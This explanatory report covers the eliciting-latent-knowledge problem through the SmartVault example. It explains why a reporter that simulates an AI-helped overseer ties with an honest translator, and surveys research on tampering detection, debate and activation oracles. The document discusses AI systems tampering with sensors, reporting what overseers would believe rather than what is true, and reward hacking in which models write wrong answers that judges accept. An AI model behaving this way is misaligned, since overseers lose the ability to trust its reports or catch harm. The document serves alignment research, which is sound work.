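# Training an AI to report what it knows, using the answers of humans who have been helped by AI

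## The predictor, the reporter and the two ways a reporter can answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A model trained to make predictions may rely on facts that it never states. The problem is how to train it to report those facts truthfully when a person asks, even if that person could not check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in this form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, and later work has largely kept their vocabulary. In one strategy they consider, AI assistants teach the people who supply the training answers, but the difficulty arises even when those people have no help.

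### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. The owner cannot operate them all, so an AI system does. Its central component is the predictor, a model trained to forecast what a camera will show next, given what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecasts, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast the second model rates highest.

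The owner only has to look at a plan's forecast result, not understand the plan, so the vault can use plans far beyond the owner's own ability. But the owner may give the same rating to a plan that protects the diamond and a plan that loses it while the camera keeps showing it. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for newcomers, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. In this report, tampering means making sensors show a good outcome that did not happen. More cameras would make tampering harder, though a capable enough planner might get round those too. Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible, but would rather not depend on an arms race between owners and their own security systems.

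The approach relies on the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a long and intricate plan, and the camera will do so only because of the photograph. Then something in the predictor's computation must reflect the photograph, or the forecast would have been wrong. A fact that the predictor uses to make its predictions but does not state is called latent knowledge. An owner who could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on this latent knowledge could reject the plan without learning how the tampering worked.

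### Adding a reporter

The reporter answers such questions. In a simplified picture, the predictor first works out what is happening and then turns the result into a video. Developers attach the reporter as a second output branch after the first stage. Its inputs are the predictor's internal state and a question in plain language.

Training the reporter requires questions with known answers. A human overseer provides the answers by watching the footage, looking at the action sequence and writing down what happened. The overseer will often be wrong about the scenes that matter most, so the obvious first strategy uses only scenes that a person can follow with confidence. In these scenes, a weak AI runs the vault, and a person can easily see anything it tries, including crude tampering. The hope is that a reporter that answers these questions correctly will also answer harder ones correctly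 when a more capable AI takes over.

This hope is plausible because the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene, and translating that representation into words looks like the natural way to answer.

### A Bayes net with four variables

Checking whether the hope holds requires some picture of what the predictor's internal state contains. Christiano and colleagues use a Bayes net, which models the world as a graph. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node also has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference is computing how likely the values of some variables are after observing others.

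Four variables will do for the vault: the action sequence *A*, whether the diamond is in the room (*D*), whether a photograph covers the lens (*T*), and whether the video shows a diamond (*V*). Arrows run from *A* to *D* and *T*, and from *D* and *T* to *V*, so the joint probability is

P(A, D, T, V) = P(A) × P(D | A) × P(T | A) × P(V | D, T).

Suppose the video shows a diamond exactly when the diamond is there or the photograph is covering the lens. An overseer who cannot follow the plan falls back on general expectations, perhaps a 10% chance that the diamond is gone and a 1% chance that the lens is covered (both numbers are invented for illustration). If the video then shows a diamond, the diamond can be gone only if the lens is also covered. The probability that both are true is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the overall probability that the video shows a diamond is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.901.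 Dividing the first figure by the second leaves the overseer with a probability of about 0.1% that the diamond is gone.

The predictor can work out what the plan does. From *A* it computes a 99% chance that the lens is covered and a 99% chance that the diamond is gone, and it forecasts with about 99% confidence that the video will show a diamond. The overseer expects the same video but reaches the opposite conclusion about the room. The overseer has made no mistake in reasoning, and the two differ only because the predictor can extract more information from the action sequence.

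Real neural networks are messier than this, as Christiano and colleagues admit. They argue that a predictor could plausibly do something like Bayes-net inference at least some of the time, and that it would be odd for a sound training strategy to fail just because the predictor did so.

### Direct translator and human simulator

The small example makes translation easier by having the human and the predictor use the same four variables. A human might instead have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's description into the human's. It searches the points until it finds the diamond, then answers with whichever of the human's values covers that position.

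A human simulator has the same access to the predictor's state, but takes only the footage so far, the action sequence and the forecast video from it. It feeds these into a copy of the human's net, infers what a human would infer, and gives that as its answer. It doesn't use anything else the predictor represents about the diamond. The two terms are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under several standards of oversight, relies on the same distinction.

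| Scene | Overseer's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training: the doors lock and the diamond stays | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| In training: a robber holds up a photograph with its edges in view and takes the diamond | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| After training: a flawless photograph covers the lens and the diamond leaves | In the room (false) | Gone | In the room (false) |

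The two reporters differ only in the last row, which is the kind of scene the developers had to leave out.

The same point holds for the training score. Let the loss be the share of training questions on which the reporter's answer differs from the overseer's. If the overseer is always right in training, both reporters have a loss of zero (assuming the predictor also understands these easy scenes). If the overseer is wrong on a share *e* of the questions, the human simulator copies the errors and keeps its loss of zero, while the direct translator has a loss of *e*, so labelling errors favour the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, partly because they find the tie hard enough. With perfect labels, the outcome depends on which reporter gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower its loss, tends to produce. If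 it produces the human simulator, the vault's search procedure will again favour plans that fool the camera.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, which adds decisions and rewards to a graph of causes. In its example, an AI answers questions about the weather. The developers can see three measurements that sunshine affects, but not the sunshine itself, so the reward can depend only on their best guess about it. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess, whether the evaluator is a human or another checking mechanism.

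They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the best possible reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator.

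The words "may" and "indifferent" limit what the second theorem shows. It gives no probability, and it does not cover a method that favours honest reporters on other grounds, such as simplicity or speed. It does show that correct labels alone cannot guarantee an honest reporter if the evaluator would be fooled in some situation. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so their agent does not have to translate points in space into "in a robber's pack".

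### What counts as a solution

Christiano and colleagues test ideas on paper, as a game between a proposer and a critic (they say "builder" and "breaker"). The proposer offers a training strategy. The critic describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how the overseer reasons. The proposer says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that world, and the critic replies with a bad reporter that would do just as well in training. The proposer can still argue that the critic's world makes no sense. If that argument fails, the strategy is rejected. The earlier vault example is one full round of this game, in which the strategy is training on easy questions and the bad reporter is the human simulator.

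The critic only has to show that the failure is plausible, not that it is likely. Christiano's earlier essay *My research methodology* illustrates the limits of plausibility with a failure story about an AI that simulates the world in terms of atoms. Christiano then withdraws the story because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer. The objection does not rule out a less extreme version, in which the AI's model is only lower-level or more alien than the human one, so that version still counts against the strategy being tested.

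However, only clear-cut failures count. The model must understand the question, give an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, and know that the answer is wrong. The best sign that it knows is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair test, but someone replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not, because people could argue about what to call that. With this restriction, Christiano and colleagues do not need a formal definition of knowledge, which they do not claim to have.

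A solution must also be competitive with the predictor that developers would train if they had no interest in honest answers. Compared with that predictor, the version with a reporter may use only a little more computation in training, must run in about the same time, and must predict about as well when nobody asks it anything. Ideally, the extra computation also grows more slowly than the predictor's own, so that it becomes a smaller share of the total as models grow. These limits matter because if plans that nobody understands turn out to work very well, someone will have a strong incentive to use them, and an honest alternative that needs many times as much computation would leave that incentive in place.

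### Worst case or typical case

Christiano and colleagues insist on strategies that work in every plausible world because they fear that a method which works on AI of about human ability could fail soon afterwards, before anyone could develop another. They also prefer this approach because testing a strategy against a toy example takes far less time than running an experiment. In *My research methodology*, Christiano estimates a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of serious failure.

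*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on when such pessimism makes sense, compares it to cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that survives this assumption will also work under milder conditions. The essay distinguishes this reason from another, that something is actively selecting for failure. In the vault, the search over plans does select against the overseer, since it favors whatever earns a good rating and may find a rare flaw in the ratings. Gradient descent is not a search for dishonest reporters, so it is fair to ask how often training produces one.

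Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) put questions of that kind to ordinary language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, using short Python programs to represent the vault. In each program, the vault is a list that contains a diamond object. A robber and a protector each run some code, and three checks (for shine, hardness and the printed name) replace the camera. The training data contain 5,000 programs that never tamper and 20,000 that might. In a tenth of those 20,000, all three checks pass although the diamond is gone. The task is to tell these programs from ones where the checks pass and the diamond is still there, without being shown which is which. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but no technique made much progress on a more realistic dataset, where the task is to judge whether a piece of code does its job. The researchers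 considered the vault dataset the least realistic of their four, so the good result there is weak evidence about real systems.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They fitted probes (simple linear readouts of a model's internal activations) using only easy questions from Alice's prompts, and tested them on hard questions from Bob's. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between a probe fitted to Bob's errors and one fitted to the truth. So the truth could usually be read from these models' activations even when their output was false. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes reproduced the model's false output.

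## How the strategy works: labels from an overseer who has had AI help

The direct translator and the human simulator do equally well when an onlooker can follow every training scene. To separate them, the developers need scenes that would fool an onlooker, labeled by someone who knows what really happened. Christiano and colleagues first try having the person who planned the tampering provide these labels. When they find a bad reporter that still does well, they give that person AI assistants.

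### The operator labels the scene

In the version without assistants, a trusted person operates the vault's machinery by hand and tries to fool people who are watching. The operator then answers questions about the scene, and the reporter trains on those answers instead of the onlookers'.

The operator has an advantage even over an onlooker with the same intelligence and knowledge. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. An onlooker who suspects a trick thinks of a different three, finds no sign of any of them and concludes that the camera is working. If the onlooker's three ideas are a random draw from the hundred, they will miss the vulnerability the operator used in 97 cases out of 100. Encryption can make the gap far wider. Someone who encrypts a message knows what it says,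 while an identical person who sees only the ciphertext might need an exponentially long time to recover it.

In the scene with vulnerability 9, a human simulator that copies the onlooker answers that the diamond is in the room. It loses a point because the operator has labelled the diamond as gone. The direct translator answers correctly as long as the predictor has detected the trick. Occasionally the operator will think of a trick that fools the predictor too, and the direct translator will also lose a point. It should still lose fewer points than the simulator, which misses every trick that the onlooker misses.

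### A reporter that checks all hundred

The operator knows more about the scene than the onlooker, but both use the same ordinary human model of the world, so the onlooker would understand the plan if the operator explained it. This makes another bad reporter possible, one that does the best inference it can within that model. It behaves like an extremely patient onlooker who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities and finds that the action sequence exploits number 9.

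Perfect inference in a model of that size is computationally intractable, but the bad reporter only has to infer as much as the predictor does. If the operator hacks the camera through vulnerability 9 and the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video, the predictor must have identified the vulnerability in some form. The bad reporter, doing the best inference it can within the human model, should then be able to identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator will also answer wrongly. The direct translator doesn't outscore the bad reporter in either case, so the two are tied again. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument skips over some subtleties about how much computation the inference takes.

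The two reporters give different answers after training if the vault's AI finds a plan that relies on knowledge no human has. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the plan exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to any person. Checking for all hundred known vulnerabilities will not reveal this one.

Checking for the known tricks makes the error worse, as the earlier four-variable Bayes net shows. Let *T* now stand for all hundred known tricks instead of just the photograph. The overseer who gave *T* a 1% chance concluded that the diamond had about a 0.1% chance of being gone. A reporter that checks for every known trick and finds none can set the chance of *T* to zero. In that net, the video shows a diamond only if the diamond is there or *T* has happened, so the probability that the diamond is gone also falls to zero.

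To do better, the net needs a fifth variable, *M*, for corrupted memory, with one arrow running from the action sequence to *M* and another from *M* to the video. Suppose that someone with this larger net works out that the plan has a 99% chance of corrupting the memory, which makes the video show a diamond whatever happens in the room. Suppose also that this person keeps the earlier 10% expectation that the diamond is gone (again, the numbers are only for illustration). Then

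P(gone | video shows a diamond) = (0.10 × 0.99) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 0.099.

The video is now almost worthless as evidence, and the estimate is back to nearly 10%. To label the scene with confidence, a person would also have to know what the plan did to the diamond, which whoever planned the theft knows.

An operator without help could not have planned it, though. They might find the right action sequence by accident, but would be as surprised by the result as any onlooker. A reporter that predicts what the operator would say could therefore still answer that the diamond is safe.

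### Extending the human model

AI help is meant to add variables like *M* to the human model. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people change their picture of the world. For one person, this includes reading books, studying at school and thinking through arguments. For humanity as a whole, it also includes making new observations, proposing hypotheses and running experiments. If AI systems learn very quickly, these processes are unlikely to keep up on their own, so Christiano and colleagues suggest having AI assistants automate them, which would make them faster and allow many more to run at once.

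For the SmartVault, the whole strategy would run roughly as follows:

1. The developers train the predictor as before. They also train AI assistants to do science and to explain the results to people.
2. The assistants teach human operators as much as possible about the world, including anything that bears on how someone could fool the vault's sensors.
3. An operator runs the vault with the assistants' help, using this improved understanding. Some of the plans involve tampering that the operator could not have devised beforehand.
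4. The same operator answers the questions about each scene, and so becomes the helped overseer.
5. The reporter trains on the operator's answers.

Memory corruption can now appear in the training data. An operator who has learned the relevant physics can carry out the plan on purpose and record that the diamond is gone. A reporter limited to the ordinary human model answers that the diamond is certainly still there and is marked wrong, while the direct translator is marked right.

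| Source of the labels | Who runs the vault | Who labels | Reporter that now loses points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy scenes only | A weak AI | A human onlooker | None |
| Human operator | A trusted person | The same person | One that copies an onlooker |
| Operator with AI help | A person taught by AI assistants | The same person | One that does its best inference in the ordinary human model |

Much of the procedure could vary. The assistants might teach people while the predictor is still in training, so that human and machine understanding grow together. The process might also produce an AI trustworthy enough to operate the vault in the human's place. Christiano and colleagues leave these details vague because they believe their objection applies to every version.

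They would still use the strategy in practice. They advise anyone who has to deal with a powerful AI at short notice to use as much AI help as possible, especially on deliberately tricky scenes. They would also like to train some reporters on data the predictor has never seen, so that it cannot predict with certainty what the human evaluators can do.

### Where honest assistants would come from

An assistant that lied about transistors would spoil the labels, and the people it taught might never notice. Christiano and colleagues name three existing proposals for training trustworthy assistants: debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. All three break a hard task into smaller ones until the smallest are easy enough for a person to judge directly.

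*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Each agent is rewarded for winning, so it gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. For example, one agent might state how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. It must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The agents repeat this with the disputed half until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

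*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of iterated amplification in which a person who cannot answer a hard question alone splits it into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model and combines their answers. The model is then trained to produce the combined answer directly, so its copies are more helpful in the next round. If all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of that person. The experiments used toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm did the splitting. Models trained this way learned to solve the problems almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, but the experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions in this way.

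*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from reward modelling, in which one model learns from a person's feedback what to reward and an agent then trains on those rewards. In the recursive form, agents trained on simpler tasks help the person judge a more capable agent. For example, a person training an AI to write novels could use earlier agents to summarise the plot and check the grammar, since that work is easier to judge than a whole novel. The approach depends on work being easier to judge than to produce. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by the early agents would lead to larger ones by later agents.

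Any of these methods might fail to produce honest assistants, but there is some encouraging evidence for debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. When a critic also argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the trained model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. But in preliminary runs the critic won almost every exchange by writing very long arguments, whether or not the solution was correct, and the researchers had to limit how much it could write to keep the training balanced.

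Christiano and colleagues set such worries aside by assuming that the assistants do science as well as their abilities and resources allow, and report the results honestly. They argue that even then, training could produce a simulator of the helped overseer, that is, a reporter that says what the helped person would conclude, whether or not it is true. The generous assumption makes this objection stronger, because a better form of debate might answer an objection that relied on dishonest assistants. Anyone who wants to use the strategy has to justify the assumption as well as answer the objection.

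### Three kinds of help

Leike and colleagues mention that an assistant can help an overseer by supplying background information, summarising large amounts of data, solving parts of a problem and interpreting the internals of the agent under training. Help for an overseer of the SmartVault can be divided into three kinds: general knowledge taught in advance, assistance with each question, and explanations of the predictor's internal state. A real system could combine them.

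General knowledge taught in advance is the closest to "doing science". An overseer who has learned how transistors can corrupt memory can apply that knowledge to every later scene without an assistant. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of teaching in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned the game without human knowledge and plays better than any person. The researchers searched its internal representations for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games. To check that a concept was teachable, they tested whether another AI could improve by studying examples of it.

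They then showed positions illustrating these concepts to four grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue the attack on the black king with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. After studying AlphaZero's choices, the grandmasters found its moves in similar positions more often than before. Four players are a small sample, but they were already among the strongest in the world, so it is striking that they had anything left to learn. The concepts came from inside the network, but the grandmasters learned them from positions on a board, without having to inspect the network.

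When AI assistants help with each question, the overseer does not need to learn anything lasting. The assistants point out evidence in the particular scene or argue for an answer, and the overseer decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with people who had no expertise in the subject. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of an AI model and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser instead argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Even after reading a debate, participants were wrong more than two times in five. That would be a serious problem in training labels, because predictable errors favour a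 simulator.

How much assistance helps also depends on what the overseer does with it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems, with or without a critic. The critic improved the judge's labels in three of the five pairs, by about 7 to 16 percentage points on a score for telling right answers from wrong ones. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but for the vault they suggest that an assistant should give the overseer something to check, such as a particular memory address, as well as a verdict.

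An assistant that explains the predictor's internal state might tell the overseer that part of the network represents corrupted memory and is active in the scene under review. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take in another model's activations and answer plain-language questions about them. In one test, the other model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. It had never trained on activations from models with this kind of secret, so what it had learned carried over to a new task.

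But an activation oracle does much the same job as a reporter, so the overseer has to ask whether it is translating the predictor's state or only producing plausible answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, warns that LatentQA, the method used to train these oracles, may lead them to memorise superficial links between activations and descriptions if the training examples are too few or too similar. Accurate-sounding answers are therefore not enough to show that an oracle has read the activations faithfully. In the vault, such an oracle could describe a working camera because most of its training scenes had one, even when the predictor's state represented corrupted memory.

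## The counterexample: a reporter that simulates the helped overseer

Suppose the assistants are honest, the overseer understands what they teach, and every training label is correct. Even in this best case, Christiano and colleagues find a bad reporter that gets a perfect training score. It works like the original human simulator but uses the enlarged human model, which now includes corrupted memory.

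### The argument step by step

1. Every training label is the helped overseer's answer to a question about a scene.
2. The training loss counts disagreements with these labels and nothing else.
3. A reporter that always gives the helped overseer's answer therefore has a loss of zero.
4. No loss can be lower than zero, so the direct translator can tie with this reporter but cannot beat it.
5. After training, the vault may meet a scene that would fool the helped overseer, although the predictor represents what really happened.

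The first four steps mean that the direct translator cannot fit the labels better than the simulator does, however many labels the developers collect. The fifth step makes this dangerous, because training may have produced a reporter that answers falsely in that scene.

The counterexample shows only that training may produce a reporter that simulates the helped overseer. Astral Codex Ten compares the choice between reporters that perform equally well in training to a coin flip, but the odds need not be even, since training may favour whichever reporter is simpler or needs less computation.

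The critic also can't win with just any bad reporter. A reporter that answered correctly in every year except 2022, when it said "banana", would score perfectly on data from other years. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because ordinary methods of discouraging needless complexity should handle them. The simulator of the helped overseer applies one rule to every scene, with no arbitrary exception of this kind, and in training that rule correctly describes where the labels came from.

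The argument would not apply if developers had labels that did not depend on anyone's judgment. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that some entrants in an early 2022 contest for solving ELK suggested getting such labels by training in simulated worlds, where the developers know the truth because they built the world. The organisers replied that a wide range of realistic simulations would be very hard to build, and that a reporter might translate honestly in simulation but not in the real world.

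A reporter might also be unable to match the helped overseer's answers exactly, because the assistants may have pointed out evidence that is not among the reporter's inputs. Some entrants hoped to create a handicap like this deliberately by randomly removing parts of the input. The Alignment Research Center answered that a simulator could still choose the most probable label given what it did see, and that if simulating a person took little computation to begin with, this version could take little too. That answer is less convincing for a helped overseer than for an unaided one, because the reporter has to reproduce the assistants' work in addition to the person's.

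It is also unclear what the simulator would say after training, when a more capable AI chooses plans that no helped human could have devised. The simulator might still imagine an operator who found the plan by accident, but Christiano and colleagues admit that this is not the most likely explanation. A more likely one might be that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions. But a reporter that drew this conclusion could end up predicting that AI's answers, which would be no safer.

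### A worked example with 100 plans

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the scoring. The training data contain 100 plans, and anyone can judge 90 of them by watching the video. Another 8 use tricks that fool an onlooker but not the human operator who planned them. The last 2 corrupt the camera's memory in a way that only a helped overseer understands.

Suppose that the diamond is gone in all 10 of the harder scenes, and that anyone who cannot follow a plan believes the video. The helped overseer labels all 100 scenes correctly, and the predictor represents every trick correctly. Plan 101 arrives after training. It removes the diamond and makes the video show it still in place, using a physical effect that the predictor represents but the assistants never discovered.

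| Reporter | Errors on the 90 easy plans | Errors on the 8 operator's tricks | Errors on the 2 memory tricks | Total errors | Answer on plan 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of an unaided onlooker | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 | In the room (false) |
| Best inference in the ordinary human model | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | In the room (false) |
| Simulator of the helped overseer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | In the room (false) |
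| Direct translator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gone |

AI help has made a difference here, since the reporter that does the best inference in the ordinary human model makes errors only on the two memory tricks. But more data of the same kind would not separate the direct translator from the reporter that simulates the helped overseer. If the developers collected a thousand times as many plans in the same proportions, the onlooker's simulator would make 10,000 errors and the ordinary human model 2,000, but the other two would still make none. Adding plan 101 to the training data would do harm, because the helped overseer would label it "in the room". The direct translator would then make its first error, while the helped overseer's simulator would still make none.

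Better assistants might discover the physical effect and explain it to the overseer, who would then label plan 101 correctly. A reporter that simulated the less informed overseer would lose a point, but one that simulated the better-informed overseer would not fail until some plan 102 that even the better assistants could not explain, if such a plan exists.

### With and without a gap in knowledge

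For a scene *s*, let *h*(*s*) be the helped overseer's answer and *t*(*s*) the direct translator's. If *h*(*s*) = *t*(*s*) in every scene that could occur in the vault, the simulator does no harm, because the owner gets the same answers whether the reporter predicts a person or translates the predictor's state. If the answers differ in a scene that the planner can bring about, the owner may lose the diamond.

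To close the gap, the overseer needs only the knowledge that would change an answer, not everything the predictor knows. The predictor may track the position of every speck of dust, but the overseer doesn't need to know those positions if the overseer can tell without them whether the diamond is in the room.

A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the post that announced the contest, suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people can understand. The commenter reasoned that if people could learn all of the predictor's basic concepts with AI help, AI systems could explain what was happening and nobody would fall for the tampering. A reply pointed out that the most accurate predictor might be incomprehensible, so developers who insisted on understandable concepts could lose out to competitors who did not.

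A small gap can be enough, because the planner searches for highly rated plans. Suppose one plan in 100,000 (again an invented figure) would fool the helped overseer. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen plans has about a 1% chance of including one of these. A planner that considers a million plans will find about ten. If the thief is good enough that no plan really protects the diamond, those ten may be the only plans that earn a good rating.

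A label can also be true when the predictor is wrong. If an operator's trick fools the predictor too, the direct translator loses a point for reporting what the predictor believes. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found a related effect in language models trained to admit that they had given false answers. On hard questions that a model consistently got wrong, training with admissions that matched the truth largely failed to make the model honest on other tests, but using admissions that matched the model's own belief restored much of that honesty. For the vault, this suggests that labels help most in scenes that both the overseer and the predictor understand.

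### What "human simulator" already meant

Many contest entrants thought AI assistance could solve the problem. They proposed using it to improve the labels, or holding debates to expose scenes in which the human simulator was misleading. The Alignment Research Center replied that the term "human simulator" already covered a reporter that simulates people with AI help. The help it had in mind was the limit of a process in which "AI helps humans train another AI who helps humans train another AI", and so on.

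In the worked example, the first round of this process might teach people about memory corruption. They would use that knowledge to train better assistants, which would discover the effect behind plan 101 in the second round, and a third round might uncover plan 102. The limit is the answer people would give once further rounds stopped changing it. A reporter that simulated the limit would be right about both plans, and would fail only on tricks that every round missed.

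This makes the simulator much less dangerous than one that copies an onlooker, but probably much harder to compute. The Alignment Research Center concedes that the simulator might be "too slow or complex", or that it might answer every question correctly. But the Center thinks anyone relying on the first possibility would need a new argument to explain why the simulator is complex and how to make sure that this complexity matters for predicting the training data.

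The second requirement is easy to overlook. The developers will stop after a finite number of rounds, and the labels will come from the people they have helped by then, so a reporter can match the labels just by simulating those people. Even if the limit is far too complex for any reporter to simulate, a reporter that stops at round two needs less computation and could still have a perfect score, and it would have more blind spots than the limit. For the same reason, a proof that the limit is always right would not make the round-two simulator safe.

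The demand for a new argument puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the strategy. This follows from the worst-case method, in which a plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. The demand isn't evidence that a gap would remain in practice, and the contest reply contains no such evidence.

Other entrants tried to detect a simulator instead of outscoring it. One idea was to train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activations, and to penalise the reporter if the predictions were accurate, since a simulator must contain a description of how people think. The Alignment Research Center answered that a simulator could be scrambled internally so that nobody could reuse the description, and still be simpler than a direct translator. Another idea was to reward answers that helped a person predict the rest of the video. But the simulator has access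 to the predictor's forecast of the video and gives the answers that best fit it within the person's own model, so these answers would help someone who reasons with that model more than true answers would.

### Mistakes in the helped overseer's labels

So far, every label has been correct. But if the assistants don't correct a mistaken belief about cameras, the simulator of the helped overseer will copy the resulting errors, just as the original human simulator copied the errors of an unaided overseer.

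By contrast, an overseer's random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, count equally against both reporters because neither can predict them. Suppose that in a set of *N* labels, a share *e* are wrong in ways a reporter can learn to predict, and a separate share *r* are wrong at random. The simulator then disagrees with about *Nr* labels and the direct translator with about *N*(*e* + *r*), so the simulator's lead is *Ne*. This lead grows with the number of labels, so training on a larger dataset of the same quality favors the wrong reporter more strongly.

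If training itself tends towards the direct translator, that tendency can outweigh a small lead. Christiano and colleagues call this a margin of error. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, they reckon developers can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. With an error rate of 1 in 100,000, for instance, there is about a 90% chance that all 10,000 labels are correct. A method that needed a billion labels would require an error rate of around one in a billion.

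AI help should make overseers' mistakes rarer, but the remaining ones may be more systematic. If the same assistants teach every overseer, a mistake in what they teach can appear in everyone's labels. Taking the majority answer of a hundred overseers would remove individual slips but not the shared mistake.

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how good an overseer is. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a precise version of this for linear learners that minimise squared error. Write the labels as *y* = *f* + *ε*, where *f* is the truth and *ε* is the supervisor's error, and let *S* be the operation that turns labels into the trained student's predictions. Because *S* is linear, the predictions are *Sf* + *Sε*, so the supervisor's error affects the student only through *Sε*. This term is zero if learning smooths the error away, but if the student can represent the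 error perfectly, all of it survives. Two supervisors with equally large errors can therefore produce very different students.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot reveal which supervisor is better, although correct labels can. None of these results is proved for a reporter, which is not a linear learner. But developers in the vault example would also need correct labels for the scenes the overseer gets wrong to find out which of the overseer's mistakes the reporter had inherited.

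More complex models seem to behave similarly. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels avoids some of the weaker model's errors but not all. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* suggests that a model is likely to learn an error if a simple rule accounts for many cases of it. For example, if raters tend to reward answers that agree with them, "agree with the rater" is an easy rule to learn and greatly reduces the loss. A model could learn "say what a well-taught human would conclude" for the same reason.

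Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about label errors and propose several remedies. The first is to change the loss so that the reporter no longer has to match the overseer's answer. The developers generate an alternative answer and ask the overseer to compare it with the reporter's. The loss is 1 if the reporter's answer is clearly worse, and 0 otherwise. An honest reporter is then not penalized just for phrasing an answer differently than the overseer would.

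But many bad answers would escape too. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance is not clearly worse than one that gave it 90%, since unlikely things happen. Christiano and colleagues think developers can deal with this by sampling many answers from the reporter to estimate the probabilities behind them.

They would also train AI critics to point out how the overseer might be wrong. If a critic raises a doubt that the overseer cannot settle, the overseer leaves the question unanswered and the scene drops out of the training data. That is acceptable as long as enough scenes remain in which the overseer is very confident. They expect finding such doubts to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both what will happen and what the human will conclude. The overseer would not have to understand the trick, since a vague but credible doubt is enough to stop a false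 label. The scene would then no longer count against the direct translator, but without a true label it would not count against the simulator either.

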